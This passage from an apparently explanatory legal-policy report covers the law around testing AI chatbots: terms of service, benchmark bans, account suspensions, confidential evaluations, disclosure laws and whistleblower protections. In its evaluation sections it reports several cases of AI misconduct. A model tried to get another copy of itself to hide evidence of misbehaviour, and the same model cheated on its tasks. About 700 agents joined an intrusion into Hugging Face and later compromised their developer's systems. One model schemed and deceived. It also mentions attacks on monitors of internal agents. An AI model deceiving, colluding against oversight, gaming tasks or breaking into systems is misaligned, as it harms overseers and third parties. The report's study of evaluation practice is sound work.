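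Courts are reluctant to award damages for that kind of loss. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), television reporters had lied on job applications to film unsanitary practices at a supermarket chain. A jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million, mostly in punitive damages. The appeals court reduced the award to $2 and held that Food Lion could not recover for the damage caused by the broadcast unless it met the requirements of a defamation claim. Food Lion had not tried to prove that the report was false.

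Companies can try to avoid this problem by setting the damages in advance. X's terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in 24 hours without permission, according to altFINS's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*. That clause covers posts rather than chatbot answers, and 3,000 answers would fall far below its threshold anyway. A chatbot company could write a stricter clause, but courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that acts as a penalty.

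Legal fees could cost a researcher more than damages. Anthropic requires users to cover its losses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, from any breach or "alleged breach" of its terms. Many courts read such clauses as covering only claims by outsiders, such as a publisher who sues Anthropic over something a user did. Anthropic could argue that its wording also covers its own lawsuit against a user. OpenAI avoids this dispute by limiting its clause to third-party claims. Its clause also applies only to users that are businesses or organisations.

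### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, published reports accusing X of tolerating hate speech after Elon Musk bought it. X sued CCDH in California in July 2023, alleging that it had broken X's terms of service by using a program to collect posts, and had borrowed another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. X did not sue for defamation, but it said that advertisers had paused their spending because of the reports, costing it tens of millions of dollars.

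Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and struck out the state-law claims under California's law against lawsuits that punish speech. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, not to how it collected the posts. X couldn't use a contract claim to recover losses caused by speech without proving what defamation law requires. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit in 2024.

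Breyer's reasoning would help a tester sued by a chatbot's maker over lost customers. It would help less if the tester had overloaded the company's servers, because the company would suffer that harm even if the tester published nothing. CCDH still had to defend a federal lawsuit for eight months before it won in the trial court.

A lawsuit over testing Grok may not be heard in California. SpaceXSI requires most disputes to go to state or federal courts in two Texas counties, under Texas law. Federal courts there, as in the Media Matters case, don't apply the state's law for dismissing such suits early. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, although users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Either side can still ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts, so one researcher's win in arbitration does little to help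 the next.

### Contracts over text that nobody owns

The medical chatbot company can't use copyright to control most of the replies in the transcripts. If its terms forbid customers from copying or publishing them, the researcher can argue that federal copyright law overrides the ban. State law governs contracts, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights "equivalent" to copyright in the kinds of works copyright covers. Courts can also set aside state law that obstructs Congress's goals.

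Genius, a song lyrics website, lost a contract claim against Google on the first of these grounds. It had permission to display the lyrics but didn't own them. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, which prohibited commercial copying. In 2022, the Second Circuit held that a promise not to copy was too similar to copyright to support a separate claim. The decision was unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

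In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), California judge William Alsup used the second ground. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them. X couldn't sue for infringement because its users owned the copyright in their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that X was trying to create a private copyright system by contract, which could block copying that the users might permit or that might be fair use. He dismissed X's claims about access to its servers separately, because X had not adequately alleged that Bright Data harmed the servers.

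Other appeals courts have enforced similar promises. In the ProCD telephone-directory case, the Seventh Circuit upheld a ban on commercial use even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a software company bought a competitor's product and reverse-engineered it, though the licence banned this. The Federal Circuit upheld the contract claim by two votes to one, reasoning that people can promise not to do things copyright law would allow. The dissenting judge objected that a seller could then abolish fair use by printing a notice on the box.

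*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford, applies these arguments to AI. Henderson and Lemley contend that copyright doesn't protect most model weights and outputs, so a developer may have nothing to license, and that courts may reject contract claims that recreate copyright protection. They expect bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful use. At the time, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts. They accept that unenforceable terms would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, but would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid.

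Developers can reply that they sell access to a service, and that a customer can owe something in return whether or not anyone owns the text. Section 301 also may not apply, because it covers works of authorship and text without a human author may not be one. In that case, the company would have no copyright claim over a chatbot's replies, but the researcher would also lose the defence under that section. The researcher could still argue, as Alsup held for X's posts, that the ban conflicts with the aims of copyright law. OpenEvidence's contract claims against Doximity survived a motion to dismiss, so at least one court has let an AI company's terms support a lawsuit between competitors.

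Henderson and Lemley's argument is most convincing for terms that restrict copying and publication. A promise not to run scripts, give a false name or bypass a filter doesn't resemble copyright, so a court has little reason under copyright law to set it aside. The medical researcher therefore has a good defence, at least in New York or California, to a claim for publishing the replies, but a much weaker one to a claim for using a script to collect them.

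### Bans on publishing benchmarks

Software companies restricted the publication of test results long before chatbots existed. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped run tests that made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmarks without its approval. Lawyers now call such a term a DeWitt clause.

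Some AI products have terms that restrict testing or publishing the results. The terms of Model HQ, an AI software product, forbid benchmarks and comparative tests without the company's consent. A customer who runs or publishes one anyway must send the company everything needed to repeat it, and the company may then run and publish its own comparative tests against any product used in the original tests. Meta's clause is narrower because it applies only to people promoting a competing product, so an academic comparison would normally be safe. A start-up that advertises a safer model by publishing Meta's failure rate would need permission, even if the figure is accurate.

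In 1999 the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of a firewall made by Network Associates, which also owned McAfee antivirus software. The company demanded a retraction, citing a notice that forbade customers to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without the company's consent. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the notice.

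The court found the wording deceptive. The notice presented the bans as "rules and regulations", which could make customers think the law prohibited reviews, and the bans didn't appear in the licence agreement. The court did not decide that every DeWitt clause is invalid, so a company that put a plainly worded ban in its contract could argue that the ruling didn't apply.

The First Amendment doesn't automatically make such a promise unenforceable either. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity but printed his name, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise, but noted that he was seeking compensation for losing his job, not for damage to his reputation. A chatbot company suing over the publication of its error rate would probably be complaining about damage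 to its reputation.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress gave individual customers clearer protection in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016. The Act voids terms in a standard contract that restrict a customer's ability to publish a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's goods, services or conduct. It also voids terms that impose a penalty for a review or transfer the copyright in it to the company. A table of chatbot error rates fits the words "performance assessment" well. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act. Researchers can't sue under it, but they can use it as a defence, because a term that breaches the Act is void from the start.

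The Act protects individuals who are parties to the contract. If a university signs for an account, the company could argue that the Act doesn't apply because no individual is a party. The Act also covers only contracts used in selling or leasing goods or services, so a company might claim that it doesn't cover a free account. It doesn't cover terms that customers had a real opportunity to negotiate.

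Companies can still prohibit the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The medical chatbot company could therefore argue that the Act protects publishing the error rates but not the system prompt. The Act also leaves defamation claims intact and doesn't give anyone a right to run tests. A company could comply by deleting its ban on publishing benchmarks and keeping its bans on scripts and jailbreak prompts, and a researcher who can't use those may have little to publish.

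California has a similar statute for consumer contracts. Consumers can themselves seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 for a first violation. A company would probably argue that someone testing a chatbot for a university study isn't acting as a consumer.

### Closing the account

A company can stop a test without going to court by suspending the researcher's account. OpenAI can suspend a user if it determines that they broke its terms or that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". SpaceXSI can suspend users at its "sole discretion", without notice and usually without a refund, and Meta reserves a similar power. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, lets its safeguards staff act on suspected violations. They can also warn users or slow their access, which would give a researcher a chance to explain before losing a study.

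The legal defences to a contract claim do little to stop a company from closing a researcher's account, because the company can do so without proving a loss or persuading a judge that copyright law allows its terms. The Consumer Review Fairness Act might void a clause that threatens suspension for a bad review, but it doesn't clearly require a company to keep serving the reviewer. A clause can therefore deter research even if no court would enforce it, unless the company has promised not to suspend good-faith testers.

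A suspended researcher can appeal to the company. OpenAI directs appeals to its support team, and SpaceXSI gives an email address. If the appeal fails, the researcher would have to sue, and would probably recover very little money. Anthropic limits its liability to the previous six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Even a successful claim may come too late for the researcher to finish testing the model, because the company may have replaced it by then. Researchers should keep their own copies of transcripts as they work, since OpenAI and SpaceXSI both reserve the right to delete accounts.

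Grok users who live in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland have slightly more protection, because SpaceXSI promises to suspend them only on a "reasonable and valid basis". But the company counts a breach of its terms as such a basis, so the promise does little for a red-teamer who has breached them by using a jailbreak prompt.

A ban also makes it riskier to continue under another name. SpaceXSI's terms exclude anyone the company has removed, so a new account would be another breach of contract. If the company has also told the researcher in writing to stay away, the researcher risks a computer-access claim under *Power Ventures*.

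## Confidentiality in commissioned evaluations and in public safety reports

A banned researcher can ask the company for permission to test instead of returning under another name. A company that agrees may offer far more access than an ordinary account provides. The maker of the medical chatbot could share the full system prompt, its internal test results and an unreleased model. In return, it would probably want a confidentiality agreement and a chance to read the report before publication.

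Signing a confidentiality agreement settles most of the trade-secret arguments in the company's favour. A customer can dispute whether asking a chatbot for its instructions is improper, but someone who promises secrecy and then publishes has plainly breached a duty. Such agreements usually exempt anything that is already public or that the signer discovers independently, but a researcher who has read the company's list of known faults and later finds one of them through an ordinary account may struggle to prove that the discovery was independent. Researchers are safer if they finish and date their tests through public access before signing.

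### What evaluators get for their silence

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has described the terms of its agreements with developers in unusual detail. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning traces and written answers to questions about risk (METR 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company that METR could not have discovered by questioning the model through a customer account, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

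Most of METR's evaluations depend on this kind of cooperation. Of the 15 reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

Evaluators must also keep some information from their own colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces leaks but leaves fewer people able to check the work. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

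### Approval, redaction and veto

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would look only for confidential information, and it reported that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR still published its finding that the model was caught cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

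METR accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Lucas Sato of METR said the public version of the August 2025 GPT-5 report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that the cuts didn't affect the conclusions or the tone. He may well be right, but readers can't compare the drafts to check.

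Anthropic has used a different arrangement, in which it writes a risk report and METR critiques it. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its own models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

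METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in private. Some of the answers were made public in the review, including that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Others stayed private. METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why the new model refused fewer requests to help with safety research, but withdrew the objection after receiving an explanation that it did not publish.

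Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, but it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point about how much the scale and training had changed since the previous model. Readers still learned METR's view that the changes might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to be very reassuring.

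Evaluators with confidential access can still reach a damaging verdict. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026).

METR had better terms in a project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that started in February 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none of them had a right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could leave the project without explanation before approving any of that information for release.

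Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, has often reported its findings through documents that developers write. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card (a report published with a model) that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that advice, but an evaluator whose findings appear in a developer's document has less control over their wording and emphasis than one that publishes separately.

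The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. When the government set up the institute, it said the institute would publish selected findings and keep some methods secret so that nobody could game the tests. Unlike a private evaluator, the institute is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. It can refuse to release trade secrets only if the public interest in withholding them outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner. The institute may find it easier to use a separate exemption for information it received in confidence.

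### The report on OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared a message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

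The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. They and OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning traces. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

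The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because the investigators could have changed the statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. The terms also look better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's approval. But Wijk and colleagues edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, whereas METR had reported no change of tone in June.

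The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. At OpenAI's request, they also examined whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. A month earlier, METR had called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test the developer's planned fixes, as The Decoder reported. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

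OpenAI shared more data than its contract might suggest. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller one. The investigators estimated that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

### Why evaluators accept these terms

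Some secrecy protects the public. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Publishing working attacks before Anthropic could fix them would help hackers and perhaps the agents themselves. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to admit outsiders. Wijk and colleagues worried that their handling of the incident might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls when drafting and redacting, but stood by their conclusions.

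That admission is also good evidence for the critics. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but uses large amounts of free computing credit. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth in six days. METR would still depend on the companies if it paid for every query, because a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate on the next. In the four-company project, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

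A right to withdraw silently can distort the public record even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies commission evaluations, three get bad results, and two of those three withdraw. The public sees one bad result in eight instead of three in ten. Nothing METR has published shows that a company left its project because of a bad result, but readers would not expect to hear about a silent exit.

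Companies have a strong case for keeping working exploits and training methods secret, but a weak case for keeping an evaluator's opinion about risk secret. A right to redact can protect the exploits and methods, so a company doesn't need a veto over the whole report. METR wants to move to redaction alone. If contracts also let evaluators announce every project at the start, companies would find it harder to suppress one.

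### Redaction under disclosure laws

Legislatures have begun to require some safety disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and developers of new frontier models to publish reports on those models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

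SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't use redactions to make a bad result look good. The public learns much less from the Act's confidential channels. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from California's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among other purposes. It also let the attorney general ask for a copy of the safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law.

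The European Union relies more on disclosure to officials. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include free expression and the exposure of wrongdoing.

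### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has no such redaction clause. Since January 2026, developers have had to publish a high-level summary of the training data for any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets. It doesn't cover the results of safety tests, but a researcher could use a summary to look for the origins of a bias.

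xAI, the company now called SpaceXSI, sued in December 2025. Its complaint described the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It argued that the state was compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that forced disclosure of its secrets was an unconstitutional taking of property.

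District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, partly because California had not promised not to enforce the law against it, but found the takings claim too abstract, PPC Land reported. xAI had to show that the required information was a trade secret. Pathway had similarly objected that OpenEvidence never identified the secret in its system prompt. A company that makes only a general objection to a summary has the same difficulty, because a summary can describe a dataset without revealing how to reproduce it.

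A law more demanding than AB 2013 might have failed in court. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could then publish. AB 2013 requires much less detail, but xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could help competitors decide what data to collect.

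Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech (speech about a product or sale), which the First Amendment lets states regulate more easily than political speech. xAI wants a stricter test that would require California to show a compelling interest and a closely tailored law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and xAI's underlying claims are still undecided.

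The Knight Institute's brief supporting the law, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large developers control the information the public needs to understand their systems. Supporters writing in Tech Policy Press fear that a win for xAI on free speech would show others how to challenge SB 53 and New York's law. Lawfare likewise expects the choice of First Amendment test to affect other AI transparency laws. The takings argument threatens SB 53 less, because a developer that can redact its trade secrets has little basis for claiming that the state has taken them. But redaction doesn't resolve a company's objection to having to write the report at all.

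### Who checks a redaction

SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a developer's redactions before publication. The attorney general can investigate and sue, and the five-year retention rule should preserve the redacted text for comparison. But an official would need some reason to suspect that a missing paragraph contained something other than a trade secret, and the developer writes the only public description of that paragraph.

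METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is a better model in some respects. METR read the redacted passages and asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It also corrected a label, saying that the "public safety" redaction also concerned operational security. The weakness was that Anthropic had invited METR and could veto the review.

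The EU's AI Office is more independent, but its staff have their own duty of confidentiality. They can tell a developer that it has removed too much, yet they can't simply publish the missing pages. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a case about a request for government records, a US federal appeals court required agencies to itemise the material they withheld and justify each exemption, so that a judge could test the reasons. SB 53 requires something like that list from developers but doesn't provide for routine review by a judge.

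A report sent to a US agency can still be hard for the public to obtain. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an agency can withhold commercial information as confidential without showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised privacy. Most unpublished safety tests would probably meet that standard.

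### Whistleblowers who have signed agreements

Suppose the medical researcher, who is bound by a confidentiality agreement, finds internal tests showing dangerous dosage errors and evidence that the company lied about them to a regulator. The researcher could rely on the immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) to report this in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The immunity applies under both federal and state trade-secret law, and it also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

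The immunity does not cover publication, whether online or through a journalist. It also does not apply if the dangerous conduct is legal, a serious gap in a field where few safety practices are compulsory. The section does not protect someone who broke into a computer to obtain the documents. It does not mention contract claims, although American courts often refuse to enforce agreements that would stop someone from reporting a crime.

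Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, and for this purpose the statute counts contractors and consultants as employees. A company that doesn't give the notice can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that person under the federal Act. But the immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim because the employee still had to prove the facts behind his defence.

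SB 53 goes further for some employees. It protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, so wrong answers about paracetamol wouldn't qualify.

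The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would extend federal protection against retaliation to independent contractors. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already protects contractors and former workers as well as current employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It permits public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. An evaluator in Paris who reported a breach to the authorities and got no response could therefore publish the evidence. An evaluator in San Francisco with the same contract would have immunity only for confidential reports to officials or a lawyer and for filings under seal.

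## Evidence on whether legal risk deters research

A company can discourage research without suing anyone, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may never start. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal or other penalties. The effect is hard to measure, partly because researchers also abandon projects for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Four reasons to give up

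The medical researcher might drop the chatbot study because a university lawyer warned that the company could sue, or because the grant ran out. The company might also have closed the researcher's account or refused to provide something the study needed, such as the model's full reasoning traces. These problems often occur together. For example, a banned user can lose prepaid fees and may also worry about being sued for signing up again.

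The right remedy depends on why a study stopped. A promise not to sue would let a study resume if a lawyer had stopped it, but it would not help a researcher who had lost access to their account or run out of money.

The most convincing evidence of a legal chilling effect would be a case in which a researcher with a specific plan, a working account and enough money stopped on legal advice. The advice should also identify the law, because fear of breaking the terms of service is little evidence that copyright deters research. Comparisons over time could help too. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office said that section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks, probably didn't cover most jailbreak research. If fear of section 1201 had been holding researchers back, tests of hosted models should have grown faster after that than tests of downloadable models, which never required an account.

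### What Longpre and colleagues documented

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) brought together much of the early evidence on whether legal risk deters AI research. Its 23 authors, most of whom worked at American universities, drew on their own experience of testing commercial models.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the paper identified an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies had promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws, but Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access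 to accounts, and not jailbreaks or hateful outputs. OpenAI extended its promise to academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper.

The researchers' accounts came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited for someone else to go first and then copied whatever that person had done without being punished. Others chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Some shared their findings only with close contacts. If many researchers follow the example of a few, one ban or lawsuit could discourage people whom the company has never contacted.

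To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the suspended users in those cases had been doing. They also said OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was skewed towards people who had chosen to do safety research. It left out anyone too worried to start, which would make deterrence look smaller than it was. But people with complaints had more reason to join an effort to change company policies, which would make deterrence look larger. They don't report how many people took part, so the paper can show what researchers worry about but not how common those worries are.

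### The Midjourney bans

The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether Midjourney's image generator produced near-copies of film images. Midjourney banned him after he first reported his results. It also banned the two accounts he opened to finish the project and kept his subscription fees. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article on the findings in January 2024.

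According to the article, Midjourney also added a clause to its terms telling users not to try to violate other people's intellectual property, and threatened "legal action or a permanent ban". Longpre and colleagues quote another clause about users whose knowing infringement costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Both clauses concern copyright held by others, such as film studios, rather than any claim by Midjourney to own the images Southen had generated. Midjourney was warning users that they might have to pay if a studio objected, which could worry anyone who tests a model for copying.

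The bans cost Southen money and interrupted his work, but he completed it. His case appears several times in the evidence given to the Copyright Office and can be mistaken for several cases. He co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues, and supporters of an exemption from section 1201 cited his bans in their written comments.

### OpenAI's "hacking" allegation

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The Times's lawyer replied that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

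Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's hacking allegation against the Times as a sign that legal risk is real. Researchers who study memorised text run tests much like the Times's, so the allegation could reasonably alarm them. But OpenAI made it while defending itself against a large lawsuit. Its motion relied on other legal arguments, such as time limits on claims about older copying, and did not ask for any remedy for the alleged hacking. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic who wasn't suing it.

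### The Copyright Office's objections

When Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against an AI research exemption in October 2024, she also examined whether section 1201 had deterred anyone.

One study in the evidence, *MasterKey* (Deng and colleagues, 2024), did report an obstacle. The researchers left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. They ran only a small test on it. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the suspensions and rate limits had restricted the study. But the researchers had not said they would have bypassed these limits if the law had allowed it, and they reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

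Perlmutter found a similar gap in the Midjourney case, where no evidence showed that the company had threatened Southen with a claim under section 1201. She also thought his article did not show that opening new accounts had taken much time or money or had narrowed the project. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of suspensions without refunds at hundreds of dollars, but she objected that they gave no support for the figure and didn't compare it with a typical research budget.

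She also pointed to several studies that had tested jailbreaks or weakened safeguards on commercial systems without apparent consequences. The supporters had written that losing an account could "by itself" dissuade researchers, which suggested that removing the legal risk might not change much. She found the "hacking" allegation vague and not clearly connected to section 1201. She did not accept requests for exemptions as evidence of deterrence, because anyone can file one.

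The U.S. Copyright Office said supporters didn't necessarily need to produce a lawsuit or a threatening letter. But Perlmutter gave weight to the fact that they cited no specific abandoned project, because she already doubted that a company could win a section 1201 claim against this kind of research.

Perlmutter's objection is persuasive on section 1201. The published studies are weaker evidence because they include only finished projects. If 50 teams planned jailbreak studies and ten gave up, the other 40 could all publish without incident and nobody would notice the missing ten. She also considered only that one statute, so her findings don't show how many researchers fear a contract claim or a computer-crime charge.

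### The supporters' replies

In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (August 2024), the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, and Joint Academic Researchers argued that the Copyright Office had never required evidence of lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters when it considered related exemptions. They also relied on an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and other professionals had warned of chilling effects.

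Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, news and video-game trade associations, told a hearing in April 2024 that he had searched this letter for any mention of section 1201 and found none. Shayne Longpre answered that the letter was for a broad community, so it referred to legal reprisals in general. People who signed it did not have to say whether they had dropped a project, and the number of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers agreed.

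Longpre himself described the closest case to an abandoned project. In the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), he said that he and others in his laboratory at MIT had considered testing OpenAI's systems for trustworthiness. They read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied. They still worried about being sued for breaking the terms, or for opening a new account after a suspension. Englund took this to mean that the laboratory had discontinued the project, but Longpre hadn't said so, and he didn't say what happened to it afterwards. The terms of service were also central to his account, and the Copyright Office can't protect anyone from a contract claim.

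Morgan Reed, president of a trade association for app developers, thought better communication could solve such problems, and said he would have tried to help if Longpre had emailed him. Longpre replied that thousands of researchers needed to test these models, while companies might have only one or two people answering requests. He knew of many leading researchers whose applications to company access programmes had failed or gone unanswered. This is evidence of poor access, but legal fear can make poor access worse, because a researcher who is afraid of the company may treat an unanswered email as a refusal instead of going ahead.

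Legal fear can also affect whether testers report a flaw they have already found. While testing a product with a client's authorisation, the security company HackerOne might discover a flaw in the underlying language model, whose developer hasn't authorised the test. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told the hearing there had been "some concern" about whether to report such flaws to the developer. She gave no number of unreported flaws, but the example shows that counting abandoned projects would miss part of the harm.

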